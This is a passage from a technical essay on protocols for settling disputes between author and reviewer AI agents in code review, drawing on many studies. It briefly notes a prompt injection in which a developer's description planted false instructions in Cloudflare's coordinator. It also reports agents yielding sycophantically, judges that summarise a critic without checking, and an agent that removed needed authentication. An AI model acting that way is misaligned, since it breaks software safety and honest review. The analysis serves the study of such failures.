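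More checkers won't necessarily help. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others often outvoted it because they had made the same mistake.

### Execution, and the Refute-or-Promote campaign

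Running the code is the most independent check, because the result doesn't depend on any model's judgment. Agarwal's *Refute-or-Promote*, a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ standard, used all three kinds of check. Agents reported the alleged defects, much as a reviewer raises objections.

For each alleged defect, one agent argued that it was real and two tried to refute it. The claim survived only if the supporter could make a plausible case and neither opponent could refute it from the code. A second round had two supporters and three opponents. The surviving claims then went to a practical test and to a critic from another model family, and a person reviewed the remaining claims.

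The process rejected about 135 of some 171 alleged security defects, or 79%, before anyone reported them to the software's maintainers. On two projects where Agarwal applied the final protocol more uniformly, it rejected 25 of 30. The filter was strict, but Agarwal didn't measure how many of the rejected defects were real.

Each kind of independence caught an error during the campaign. In one case, three agents had misread a technical specification in the same way, and an agent with a fresh context corrected them. That agent also ran on a more capable model, so the fresh context may not fully explain the correction.

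The outside critic examined 19 proposed fixes that agents from the first model family had approved, and found errors in three. This result comes closest to testing a contest protocol, because the fixes would otherwise have gone ahead. With only 19 fixes, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 40%.

A single test settled the OpenSSL false alarm described earlier. Agarwal says in some places that more than 80 agents agreed that the flaw was real, and in others that ten dedicated reviewers did so during a campaign of more than 80. Either way, they shared a wrong assumption about how the software behaves, which the test exposed. Agarwal then required a practical test for security claims. But tests can also mislead. In a later project, one seemed to confirm a flaw because it had detected its own calculation and not the library's behaviour.

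The procedure can also dismiss a true objection, as it did with the lcms2 flaw. The agents thought nobody could realistically trigger the flaw. A person overruled them, and an agent with a different assignment then found a practical way to trigger it. Agarwal suggests that a fresh agent could argue for every unanimously rejected claim, but hasn't tested this.

It is hard to say which parts of the protocol were responsible for the results. One experienced person ran the whole campaign and never tried it with individual parts removed. The protocol also changed during the campaign, gaining 56 written rules from failures on OpenSSL alone, and the choice of project may have mattered more than the method. The model subscription cost about $250, not counting that person's time.

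A filter this strict could do a lot of harm in ordinary code review. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 objections were right. A process that rejected 79 of the 100 would dismiss at least 39 right ones, even if it caught all 40 wrong ones.

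## When does a third party judge a dispute better than the two sides?

An adjudicator reads the argument between author and reviewer before ruling on it, whereas the checker in re-verification does not see that argument. The adjudicator can use what each side has noticed, but a side that merely argues better may also persuade it. In the experiments so far, third parties helped most when they checked both sides' claims themselves.

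### What the adjudicator sees and decides

The adjudicator needs the task or specification, the work as it stood when the reviewer objected, the objection, the author's answer, and the evidence. In the leap-year dispute, it would get the calendar rule, the function, the claim that the function rejects 29 February 2000, the author's reply that it doesn't, and the output of the harness's own run with that date as input.

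The adjudicator should also be able to open files other than the one under review. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a judge called seven claims unverifiable because they concerned things outside the file, such as missing tests or a field defined elsewhere.

As in a rebuttal round, the author's answer should cite something that others can check. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), a proposal for automated peer review of research, would have the author appeal by citing the log, configuration or other artifact that corrects the reviewer's misreading.

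The adjudicator may uphold, reject or narrow the objection. It must also be able to rule that the evidence is inconclusive, and preferably propose a test that would settle the dispute. It shouldn't write the repair, because it would then have its own work to defend. If it upholds the objection, someone still has to compare the author's next revision with the original.

The third party should receive both positions at once, because a judge that hears them in turn may favour the last speaker. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had their debaters write simultaneously for this reason.

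The judge should see the positions without labels such as "author" or "senior security reviewer". *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested model judges for 12 biases, including deference to authority and a preference for length, and found that even strong judges remained susceptible to several. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes earlier work in which models deferred more to first-person claims than to third-person ones, so the harness could rewrite "I'm sure this breaks on leap years" as "The function rejects 29 February 2000."

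Showing the judge the two sides in random order stops a preference for the first or second position from always helping the same side, but it doesn't remove the preference. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two options swapped places. As when comparing revisions, the harness can run the judge in both orders and treat the dispute as unsettled if the verdicts differ.

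Hiding identities discards some evidence. *Adjudicator* (2025), a system for correcting mislabelled data, includes a Firefox bug report that a reviewer had closed as invalid. Three agents voted to overturn that decision, and developers eventually reopened and fixed the bug. One of the agents had compared track records and found that 45% of the reviewer's past decisions had not stood, compared with 5% for the developer who appealed. This is only a case study, but track records are clearly relevant. The harness can add them afterwards, as in the earlier calculation that combined an author's confidence with a reviewer's record, so the adjudicator doesn't need to know who wrote what.

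### The same argument, as a follow-up or side by side

Kim and Khashabi provide the best-known evidence for showing both positions together. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five sets, covering common sense, logic, medicine and general academic subjects. They then paired each model's answer with the reasoning of another model that had chosen a different answer. The first answer was right in about half of the pairs (40% for GPT-4.1 nano and 46% for GPT-4o mini), and the opposing answer was right in the rest.

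In one condition, the opposing reasoning arrived as the user's next message. In the other, the model received the question and both responses in a fresh prompt and had to decide which was correct. The table shows how often each model adopted the opposing answer.

| Model | First answer right, follow-up | First answer right, side by side | First answer wrong, follow-up | First answer wrong, side by side |
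|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
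| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

When the two answers were presented side by side, every model except GPT-4o mini abandoned fewer right answers, but those seven models also corrected fewer wrong ones. If we treat the opposing answer as an objection, the average wrongful acceptance rate fell from 45% to 31%, while the wrongful rejection rate rose from about 34% to 44%.

Balanced accuracy rose only from 60.6% to 62.3%. Most of that gain came from Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, which each improved by about seven points. The other six models changed by less than two points, and three of them got worse. For most of these models, the side-by-side format made switching rarer but did not make them much better at judging when to switch.

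At these average rates, the side-by-side format makes fewer errors than the follow-up format only if less than about 57% of objections are right. In the earlier example, where 60 of 100 objections are right, the side-by-side format would make 39 errors and the follow-up format 38. Accepting every objection would result in 40 errors.

That is a weak result for adjudication, but the experiment had no real third party. The judge was the same model that gave the first answer, so it probably shared whatever misconception produced that answer. Kim and Khashabi also don't report randomising the order of the responses, which they labelled "First" and "Second".

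Their clearest result may be about wording. When a follow-up gave only the opposing answer, in the neutral form of something to assess, the models gave up 16.4% of their right answers. When the user simply wrote that the answer "should be" the other option, they gave up 75.7%. Neither message contained a reason. (The neutral one also told the model to consider its earlier analysis, which may explain part of the difference.)

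When author and reviewer agents argue in one conversation, each sees the other's arguments as follow-up messages. The author may therefore give up correct code too easily, and the reviewer may be too quick to withdraw a correct objection. It is safer to collect the arguments in that conversation and have a fresh session rule on them. Kim and Khashabi similarly advise people who want to correct a model to present the disagreement as an evaluation task in a new session.

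A later test of small open models partly supports this. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) found that an objection was much more persuasive if it named a specific alternative answer. When every objection named one, the models in three of five set-ups gave in more often if the objection came after they had answered than if it came before, so having already stated a position didn't protect them.

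The newest models in Kim and Khashabi's experiment date from spring 2025. Current models may give in less often or respond to different cues, so a team should repeat the comparison on its own agents before relying on these rates.

### MARS: the ruling comes before the author's answer

*MARS* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that works more like a conference with no author response. This system solved fewer programming tasks than Adversarial Review in the trial described earlier. An author agent answers a question and shows its reasoning. Several reviewers then assess the answer without seeing one another's reviews, each giving a decision, a justification and a confidence score. A meta-reviewer resolves conflicts between the reviews and accepts or rejects the answer. If it rejects the answer, it sends the author its reasons and suggestions for revision.

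The confidence score comes from the average probability of the tokens in the review, so the meta-reviewer may learn more from it about how predictable the wording is than about whether the objection is right.

In MARS, Wang and colleagues excluded the author agent from the review stage to save tokens and so that it wouldn't have to sort through conflicting comments. On a set of graduate-level science questions, MARS with GPT-4o mini used about 7,900 tokens per question and got 48.3% right. A round-table debate used about 17,100 tokens and got 47.5% right. A single attempt with no review used 677 tokens and got 43.3% right, so MARS saves tokens only relative to debate.

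After the meta-reviewer rules, the author is prompted to insist on its first answer if it disagrees, and its latest answer stands when the rounds run out. This is odd because the author can overrule the meta-reviewer but can't first show it why an objection is wrong. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers may still be overturned.

One of their variants shows that the meta-reviewer doesn't reliably filter out bad objections. They gave the reviewers personas, such as conservative or aggressive, hoping for more varied criticism. Accuracy fell in 11 of 15 combinations of model and question set. When an answer was right, the aggressive reviewers tended to criticize it needlessly, which confused the meta-reviewer and led to unwarranted changes. The models were older, and the most capable were GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B.

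An author's answer could help with that problem. The meta-reviewer could merge the objections into one list, let the author answer it once, and then rule. This avoids the conflicting comments, adds two calls, and is needed only when a reviewer has rejected the work. A fair test would use the same drafts and reviews with and without the author's answer, and count how many right and wrong objections remain in each case.

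### Does a judge gain from hearing both sides?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes close to that trial. One model, in the author's position, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. A critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The study mainly compared this judge with one that heard only the author's side.

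Adding the critic helped in three of five model pairings. The judges' scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Their rate of endorsing wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected right ones about as often as before. Adding a second advocate for the author's side instead of a critic didn't produce the same gain on the programming problems.

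In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge largely stopped checking. For example, Elasky and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. It summarised the critic's claims instead of testing them. An adjudicator's instructions should therefore require it to trace the code or run an example before it rules, and a team should inspect some rulings to see whether it did.

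The author's rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges that read the full exchange agreed with judges that saw only the opening positions in 94% to 99% of cases. For this kind of task, a ruling based on the work and one independent critique is therefore nearly as good as one made after several rounds, and it costs less.

This probably understates the value of an author's answer in code review. The critics mostly erred by approving wrong solutions, so the authors had few false objections to refute. The judges could also see everything relevant to the problem. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier studies found larger gains from debate when the debaters had read a text that the judge couldn't see. An author agent is in that position if it still has the original conversation and knows, for example, that the user asked for old dates to be rejected. It should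 always be able to give the adjudicator such information, even if it doesn't need to defend the century rule again.

### Cloudflare's coordinator

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare uses a form of adjudication in its AI code review system. Up to seven specialist reviewers inspect a proposed change for problems such as security flaws, slow code or missing documentation. A coordinator, which usually runs on a more capable model, then decides which of their findings to post. According to Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes in its first 30 days.

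The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that are speculative, trivial, false or contrary to the project's conventions. It checks uncertain findings by reading the source code. The reviews average about 1.2 findings, which Cloudflare says is deliberately low.

Its rules also favour approval. A single warning doesn't block an otherwise clean change from merging, though a critical finding does. Human reviewers can force approval by commenting "break glass", and did so for 0.6% of changes.

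Cloudflare spends an average of $1.19 per review, and the median review takes 3 minutes and 39 seconds. A small change gets only one reviewer and a cheaper coordinator, and its review costs 20 cents on average, while a full review averages $1.68. The most capable models, which Cloudflare reserves for the coordinator, account for about 52% of the total cost, so coordinating and judging cost roughly 60 cents per review.

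A developer can reply to a finding, and the coordinator considers the reply at the next review, after the developer pushes new commits. The coordinator treats a reply of "won't fix" or "acknowledged" as resolving the matter. If the developer writes "I disagree", the coordinator reads the justification and either drops the finding or argues back.

The first rule makes sense for engineers who have authority over their code and have to live with the result. An author agent under the same rule could dismiss every finding in two words, including the correct ones. In a pipeline of agents, only the second kind of reply should be available, and someone other than the coordinator should judge it. The coordinator is no longer neutral by the time the author disagrees, because it has already decided that the finding was worth posting.

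Cloudflare also found that a developer's description could introduce false instructions into the coordinator's prompt and interfere with its judgment. The prompt uses tags to separate its parts, and the description could contain the same tags. The system now removes those tags. Any adjudicator that reads arguments from two interested parties needs similar protection.

Cloudflare's system shows that a judging step is affordable at this scale, but we can't tell how often the coordinator rules correctly. Cloudflare doesn't report how many findings the coordinator drops, how many of those were right, or how many posted findings are wrong. We can't infer this from the low rate of forced approvals either, because most findings don't block anything and developers can dismiss the others with a reply.

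### Judges that approve too readily

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of error on comments similar to code-review objections. Fourteen models judged whether individual comments on students' faulty Python programs were valid. Human experts had labelled comments written by six of the models. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge could have high overall accuracy while accepting most of the invalid ones.

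In the example with 60 right objections and 40 wrong ones, an adjudicator with these rates would dismiss two or three of the right ones but uphold 30 of the wrong ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge at catching invalid comments, caught 53.5% of them but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. It would make about 28 errors in that example. If 90 of the 100 objections were right, it would make about 19 errors, compared with ten if every objection were accepted.

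The study's design may have encouraged agreement with the comments. The prompt described each comment as the work of a teaching assistant and asked a yes-or-no question about it. The prompt also warned that the comments might be invalid, but nobody defended the student's code. A judge that tends to say yes would favour the reviewer if asked "Is this objection valid?" but the author if asked "Is this code correct?" In the study by Elasky and colleagues, two of the three judges that gained from a critic leaned towards endorsing the author's solution when they saw nothing else. The third, Claude Opus 4.5, leaned towards rejecting it. An adjudicator asked to choose between two opposing statements cannot simply say yes, though none of these studies tested that approach on code objections.

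Response length can also bias a judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* padded responses with meaningless text and measured a bias of 0.547 for the weakest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. A word limit for both sides is a simple precaution. Carro and colleagues allowed their debaters 100 words per turn, mainly to keep human judges attentive.

### Do more judges help?

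A panel is an obvious remedy for one unreliable judge, but judges that run on the same model tend to make the same errors, as earlier evidence on re-verification suggested. If the correctness of *n* judges' votes has correlation *ρ*, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the correlation was at least 0.944 among Qwen3 judges of the same model, so three votes were worth barely more than one. For the MiniMax judges it was about 0.7, which makes three votes worth about 1.25.

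Using different models as judges helps more, but not always enough. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a majority vote of 14 judges caught only 19.2% of invalid comments. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised that to 30.9%, with 95.5% of valid comments still accepted. But about a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them.

Letting the judges discuss the case can make their judgments worse. In panels of similar model judges, Carro and colleagues found that a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected itself. This happened even when the judges with the right answer started out more confident. The effect reversed in diverse panels. No method of combining model judges reliably improved accuracy, even with up to seven judges.

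High agreement doesn't prove that a panel is right, either. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used judges from three model families to rule on reviewers' findings, with a second look at uncertain cases. The judges were unanimous in 91.6% of rulings, and the second look reversed only 2.7%, but these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a second model agreed with all 40 rulings it rechecked. The study warns that both models could still share errors, and that even the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 7%.

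### When should a person rule?

People seem to gain more reliably than model judges from hearing both sides. Carro and colleagues had 507 participants judge unfamiliar claims about science and technology. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate made no significant difference. In the main comparison for model judges, the same kind of debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

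Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong more than 40% of the time, and both models were much more accurate. A person who doesn't know the code is therefore a poor replacement for a capable model that can run it.

A person should decide disputes about what the work is for. If the program only handles appointments from this year on, someone who knows this can decide whether a missing exception for 2400 matters. The same goes for choosing between simpler and faster code, or deciding whether to add a feature that the specification doesn't mention. *Review the Code, Not the Story* leaves similar questions to human reviewers and editors, because code can show how somebody obtained a result but not whether the result is important.

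Some disputes need a person because the adjudicator lacks the information to settle them. Cloudflare warns that its reviewers often don't know why a system was designed the way it is, and can't check whether a change to a shared interface will break programs that depend on it. A person who knows those systems can at least say whom to ask.

A person should also confirm any ruling that could expose customers' data or delete records if it is wrong, even when the models agree. The earlier dispute about encryption keys is one such case.

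The harness can also send a person any verdict that changes when the two positions swap places. With a judge like MiniMax-M2.7, that would be about one dispute in seven. The person should get the same material as the adjudicator, with the positions still unlabelled, and should decide before seeing the model's ruling.

People should also check a random sample of the rulings on which every judge agreed. If they reviewed only split verdicts, they would never see the errors that all the judges share.

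## How should a dispute end when neither side yields?

A pipeline can send a dispute to an adjudicator, but first it has to detect that the author and reviewer are no longer making progress. Many pipelines don't check for this and simply stop after a fixed number of rounds, whether or not the dispute is resolved.

Disputes can end in four ways, and each calls for a different response:

| Ending | Example | What should happen next |
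|---|---|---|
| Agreement on evidence | The harness runs the correct date function on "2000-02-29" and gets a date. The reviewer withdraws its objection. | Keep the function and close the objection |
| Agreement without evidence | The function lacks the 400-year exception, but its author replies that it has already dealt with leap years. The reviewer withdraws its objection. | Run the disputed date before closing the objection |
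| A limit | After three rounds, the reviewer still reports a bug and the author still denies it. | Ask a person or apply a default rule |
| A cycle | The author of the defective function deletes the century rule, so 2000 works but 1900 becomes a leap year. The reviewer objects, the author restores the rule, and 2000 fails again. | Stop, and ask for one repair that handles both years |

If a pipeline records only that a dispute has finished, nobody can tell these endings apart afterwards. In each case there is a version of the code to merge and the agents have stopped, even if a cycle stopped only because it reached a limit. Agreement without evidence can even look like the best outcome, because no objection remains open.

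Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, recommends that every automated loop end in a named state, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and that an error or a spent budget never count as success. Macedo classified 50 public loop designs by hand and found that 74% named their end states. Named states would distinguish a settled dispute from one that ran out of budget, but they would not show whether an agreement was well founded. A contest protocol therefore also has to record the evidence that closed each objection.

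### A run that ended on its budget

*When AI Reviewers Cannot Agree*, published in July 2026 by the software security vendor Contrast Security, describes one run in detail. An author agent built a safer way for users to change their email address, with a password check and a confirmation message to the old address. But it left in place an older route that still changed the address immediately.

The reviewers agreed that this was a flaw but proposed three remedies. One told the author to reject email changes that came by the old route, another to strip the address from the request, and a third to ignore the address. The author first rejected every request that contained an address, which broke existing programs that sent back the whole user record with each update. When the author fixed that in the next round, four reviewers reported the old route again. The loop reached its limit after three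 rounds and about half an hour, with 37 findings left. Seven of them were blocking, meaning serious enough to stop a merge, up from one earlier in the loop.

Contrast Security blames the conflicting wording and the difficulty of keeping two functions consistent. That explanation is plausible, but the company doesn't report a rerun with the three remedies merged into one. Whether the code strips the address or ignores it, the request succeeds and the address stays as it was, so a single test of that behaviour would have accepted either repair.

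The run may also have contained a cycle. Rejecting every request presumably closed the old route, and the next repair reopened it. A saved test would have caught this at once. Contrast Security's *Too Many Cooks* gives a clearer example of a change made and then undone. An author agent added correct authentication to a function that deletes database records, then removed it after a product reviewer objected that the specification hadn't asked for it.

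These are two runs that a vendor chose to write about. Contrast Security says most of its runs converge but gives no failure rate.

### Stopping too late and agreeing too early

Larger studies suggest that agents often misjudge when to stop. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, labelled the failures in 1,642 records from seven multi-agent systems. Repeated steps made up 15.7% of the labels, failure to recognise that a task was complete 12.4%, and stopping too early 6.2%. The percentages for the 14 failure types add to 100, so they are shares of the failures, not of the runs. The agents mostly used models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

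A cycle detector for disputes should look for repeated versions of the work, not repeated actions, because an agent may have good reason to repeat an action, such as reading a file twice. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of successful runs with Gemini 3 Flash and 59% of failed ones.

Agents can also deadlock, which *DIG to Heal* (2026) describes as every agent waiting while work remains. This could happen in a dispute if the author waited for a failing test while the reviewer waited for revised code. The round counter would never advance, so the harness needs a time limit too.

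Early agreement seems to be the more serious problem. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones and found premature consensus in 71% of the failed ones and 20% of the successful ones. The agents mostly answered questions and didn't review code, and the comparison can't show that agreeing early caused the failures. But agents also became more confident when their answers were wrong, so a pipeline shouldn't end a dispute just because both sides say they are sure.

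Pitre and colleagues then trained a small statistical model to predict premature consensus one round ahead, using signals such as disagreement and changed answers. It caught 69% of the cases, and 60% of its warnings were correct. For a dispute over code, requiring a check before any objection closes is simpler.

### Does the limit cover the whole loop?

In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories of agent software and confirmed 68 loops with no effective limit, across 47 projects. One program kept calling a model as long as the model kept requesting web searches. It would probably stop eventually, but only the model's output determined when.

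The rule "repeat until the reviewer approves" has the same weakness. In Shrivastava (2026), *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, a small Llama model wrote and revised answers to 60 questions while a critic running on the same model commented on them. Each loop could run for up to six rounds and would stop early if the critic approved. The loops ran for 6.0 rounds on average, so the critic's approval apparently never ended one early.

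Qiu and Gill's round limit covers only a single exchange between reviewer and critic, so the number of edits needs a separate limit.

### Do further rounds help?

In *More Rounds, More Noise*, Song (2026) tested whether reviewing a work a second time improves the review. Claude Opus 4.6 again reviewed the 30 works with planted errors from the Cross-Context Review trial. In the fullest version of the test, the reviewer then asked questions, a fresh session answered them in the author's role, and another session reviewed the work again with access to the questions and answers.

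| Type of review | Planted errors found | False findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 2.64 | 5.23 | 0.376 |
| Second review with questions and answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 0.303 |
| Second review with questions only | 2.96 | 9.17 | 0.293 |
| Second review from scratch | 3.10 | 9.70 | 0.263 |

With questions and answers, the second review added about nine false findings for each new error it found, and it found no new errors in half the works. In a pilot with ten works, a third round lowered F1 from 0.270 to 0.216. Song attributes this to reviewers inventing problems when they are told to look again after reporting the obvious ones. Some reviewers also started criticising the author's answers instead of the work, and telling them not to helped only a little.

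The scoring exaggerates the drop. Song counts a repeated finding against precision, much as if it were wrong. Leaving out the repeats shrinks the gap between one review and the question-and-answer version by more than a third, according to a rough recalculation from the published averages. A real error that Song hadn't planted would also count as a false finding. Nobody revised the work between rounds, so the second review had less to find than it would in a live pipeline.

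Song's reviewers looked for new errors, whereas a rebuttal round tests whether an existing objection is right. The results therefore support restricting new objections after the first round, but they are not a reason to avoid rebuttals. If a team has the resources for more reviewing, Song recommends running several reviews in parallel. Keeping only the findings that appeared in at least two of three independent reviews gave an F1 of 0.393.

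Published limits mostly range from two to five rounds. Song's main trial used two, DIAGPaper and Contrast Security's email run used three, and Adversarial Review allows five. Shrivastava used six, but the first draft scored about as well as the sixth and used 86% fewer tokens. Picking the best draft from each run would have raised the average score by 0.115 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that gain is luck, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, but it is still a reason to save every version. These results don't establish the best limit for disputes over code, though two or three rounds seems a sensible starting point.

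### A stopping rule

The rule below combines these precautions. A "check" is a validated test, a static analysis result or a ruling by an independent checker. Both `finish` and `escalate` end the loop and record the reason.

```
for round = 1 to 3:

    for each claim from the reviewer:
        if it repeats a closed objection:
            reopen that objection only if there is new evidence
        else if round = 1 or it concerns code changed last round:
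            record it as OPEN
        else:
            log it for a person to read later

    for each OPEN objection:
        collect evidence from both agents
        if a check shows it is right:       mark it UPHELD
        else if a check shows it is wrong:  mark it REFUTED
        else if the agents agree about it:  mark it UNCHECKED

    if any objection is UPHELD:
        the author revises a copy of the work
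        if the copy matches an abandoned version or undoes a repair:
            escalate("cycle")
        mark UPHELD objections whose checks now pass as REPAIRED

    left = blocking objections still OPEN, UPHELD or UNCHECKED
    if left is empty:
        if the work did not change this round:
            finish("agreed on evidence")
    else if everything in left is UNCHECKED:
        escalate("agreed without evidence")
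    else if round > 1 and left has not shrunk:
        escalate("stalled")

escalate("limit")
```

An objection counts as closed once it is refuted, repaired or unchecked. If the author changed the work, the loop continues even when no objections remain open, so that the reviewer can look at the new code. The finished revision replaces the original only if it wins a comparison between the two.

Suppose the date function lacks the 400-year exception to the century rule for leap years. In the first round, a test on 29 February 2000 fails, so the objection is upheld. The author deletes the century rule and the test passes. In the second round, the reviewer objects that the function now wrongly accepts 29 February 1900. This objection is admissible because it concerns changed code, and a check confirms it. The author then restores the century rule. The code now matches an abandoned version, so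 the harness escalates the dispute as a cycle. Whoever receives it sees the two failing dates together, which makes the missing exception much easier to spot.

The ban on reopening objections without new evidence exists because agents repeat themselves. In *AstroReview* (2025), a system for reviewing telescope proposals, reviewers sometimes repeated the same comments while the author made only superficial edits. The system therefore stops when consecutive drafts are nearly identical and the score has stopped changing. Similar text is a riskier signal for code, where deleting one line can change how a program handles every date in 1900. Comparing only consecutive drafts can also miss a cycle, because each draft differs from the one before it.

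Comparing a draft with all the earlier ones takes little computation if each has a fingerprint, a short code computed from its text. Identical texts always produce the same fingerprint. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes an agent that fingerprints its last 20 tool calls, catches identical calls within three repetitions, and asks whether to allow them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a similar method, along with a check for several steps without progress. In a dispute, the harness could fingerprint the code after removing comments and spacing. This would miss a bad repair that the author had rewritten in different words, but the saved tests should still catch it.

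Contrast Security proposes that a person take over if the number of blocking objections doesn't fall from one review to the next. In its email run, this test would have stopped the loop after the second review. Several of the seven blocking findings evidently described the same flaw, so the harness should merge duplicates before counting. The test will also stop some disputes that are making progress, for example when repairing a crash exposes two defects that the crash had hidden.

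No published trial appears to have tested this combination of rules. The harness can at least count how often disputes stop for each reason, and a team can then inspect a sample of disputes from each group.

### Who prevails by default?

An escalated dispute needs a recipient, and a person may not look at it for hours. A default rule determines what happens to the work until someone does, or permanently if nobody does.

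In the earlier example, the reviewer objects that two simultaneous requests can book the same appointment, and marks the objection as severe. The author replies that the database prevents this. The reviewer's test hasn't failed in 1,000 runs, and after three rounds neither agent has conceded.

| Default rule | What happens | If the objection is right | If the objection is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
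| The author prevails | The code stays as it is | Double bookings continue: a wrongful rejection | No harm |
| The reviewer prevails | The author adds a lock around each booking | The double bookings stop, if the lock works | The program has a needless lock that may slow it down: a wrongful acceptance |
| Severity decides | The reviewer prevails because the objection is marked severe | The same as when the reviewer prevails | The same as when the reviewer prevails |
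| A person decides | Someone who knows the database checks its settings | The person probably orders a repair | The person probably closes the objection |

If the reviewer had marked the objection as minor, the severity rule would have favoured the author.

The best default depends on which objections remain unresolved. Suppose 20 disputes reach the limit, ten over objections marked severe and ten over minor ones. Seven of the severe objections and five of the minor ones are right, for a total of 12. A person who knows the system decides correctly 80% of the time.

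| Default rule | Wrongful rejections | Wrongful acceptances | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author prevails | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| The reviewer prevails | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Severity decides | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| A person decides | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 4 |

The severity rule makes as many errors here as always favouring the reviewer, but the correct objections it rejects are all minor. That advantage disappears if the severity labels are unreliable, because a reviewer that marks everything as severe always wins. In the run where the author removed authentication, the product reviewer's complaint had the same severity label as the security findings. Contrast Security's solution is to forbid removing a security control in response to a non-security objection. This will leave some unnecessary controls in place, but that is usually less harmful than removing a necessary one.

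A person is a good default only if they know the system. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, people judged unfamiliar claims with 58% accuracy. At that rate, a person would get eight or nine of the 20 disputes wrong, no better than always favouring the reviewer.

A team should estimate these numbers from its own unresolved disputes, because a reviewer's overall precision could mislead. Tests will already have settled many simple claims, so the remaining objections may be right more or less often than average. If needless changes and missed defects do equal harm, the author should win by default when fewer than half of the unresolved objections are right.

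Giving one agent the final say may help by itself. In ChatDev, a group of agents that imitates a software company, the product officer sometimes ended discussions without the chief executive's consent. Cemri and colleagues gave the chief executive the final say, which contributed to a 9.4% gain in task success. But an agent with the final say can still choose the wrong side. Pitre and colleagues found that a hierarchy made agents switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall.

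Deciding who is right also doesn't produce a working repair. In the email run, the reviewers were right about the old route, but ruling for them would have demanded a repair that the author had already failed to make. Ruling for the author would have released the flaw. If the change hasn't merged yet, the harness can hold it back. The delay is worthwhile when a check has upheld a severe objection. If the objection is minor and nobody could prove it, the original can go ahead with the objection on record.

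## Which protocol gives the most protection for its cost?

No study has run all five protocols on the same objections, so they cannot be ranked by a single score. The table combines results from separate studies, with missing results marked "not measured".

| Protocol | Error it reduces | Error it may increase | Added model calls | Added delay | What it needs | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
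| Required failing test | Wrongful acceptance (rate not measured) | Wrongful rejection of objections that are hard to test | About 40 to write a test, plus one to check it against the specification | Up to 10 minutes per test in *ExecCritic* | A runnable environment and an independent reader of the specification | Good on writing tests; whole protocol not measured |
| Rebuttal round | Wrongful acceptance (rate not measured) | Wrongful rejection, when the reviewer yields to a fluent reply | Two per round | Not measured separately | A reviewer that can reply and look things up in the code | Several trials, but of pass rates and agreement with human reviewers |
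| Confidence gate | Harmful revisions (wrongful acceptance not measured) | Wrongful rejection | None for an instruction, about five for repeated sampling | Not measured, probably slight | Past cases with known results, for calibration | Many trials of self-correction, few with an outside reviewer |
| Independent re-verification | Wrongful acceptance and bad repairs (rates not measured) | Wrongful rejection, when the tests miss what a repair fixed | One for the check, two more if a model compares the versions | Not measured | A runnable environment, ideally with a second model family | Parts measured separately; whole protocol not measured |
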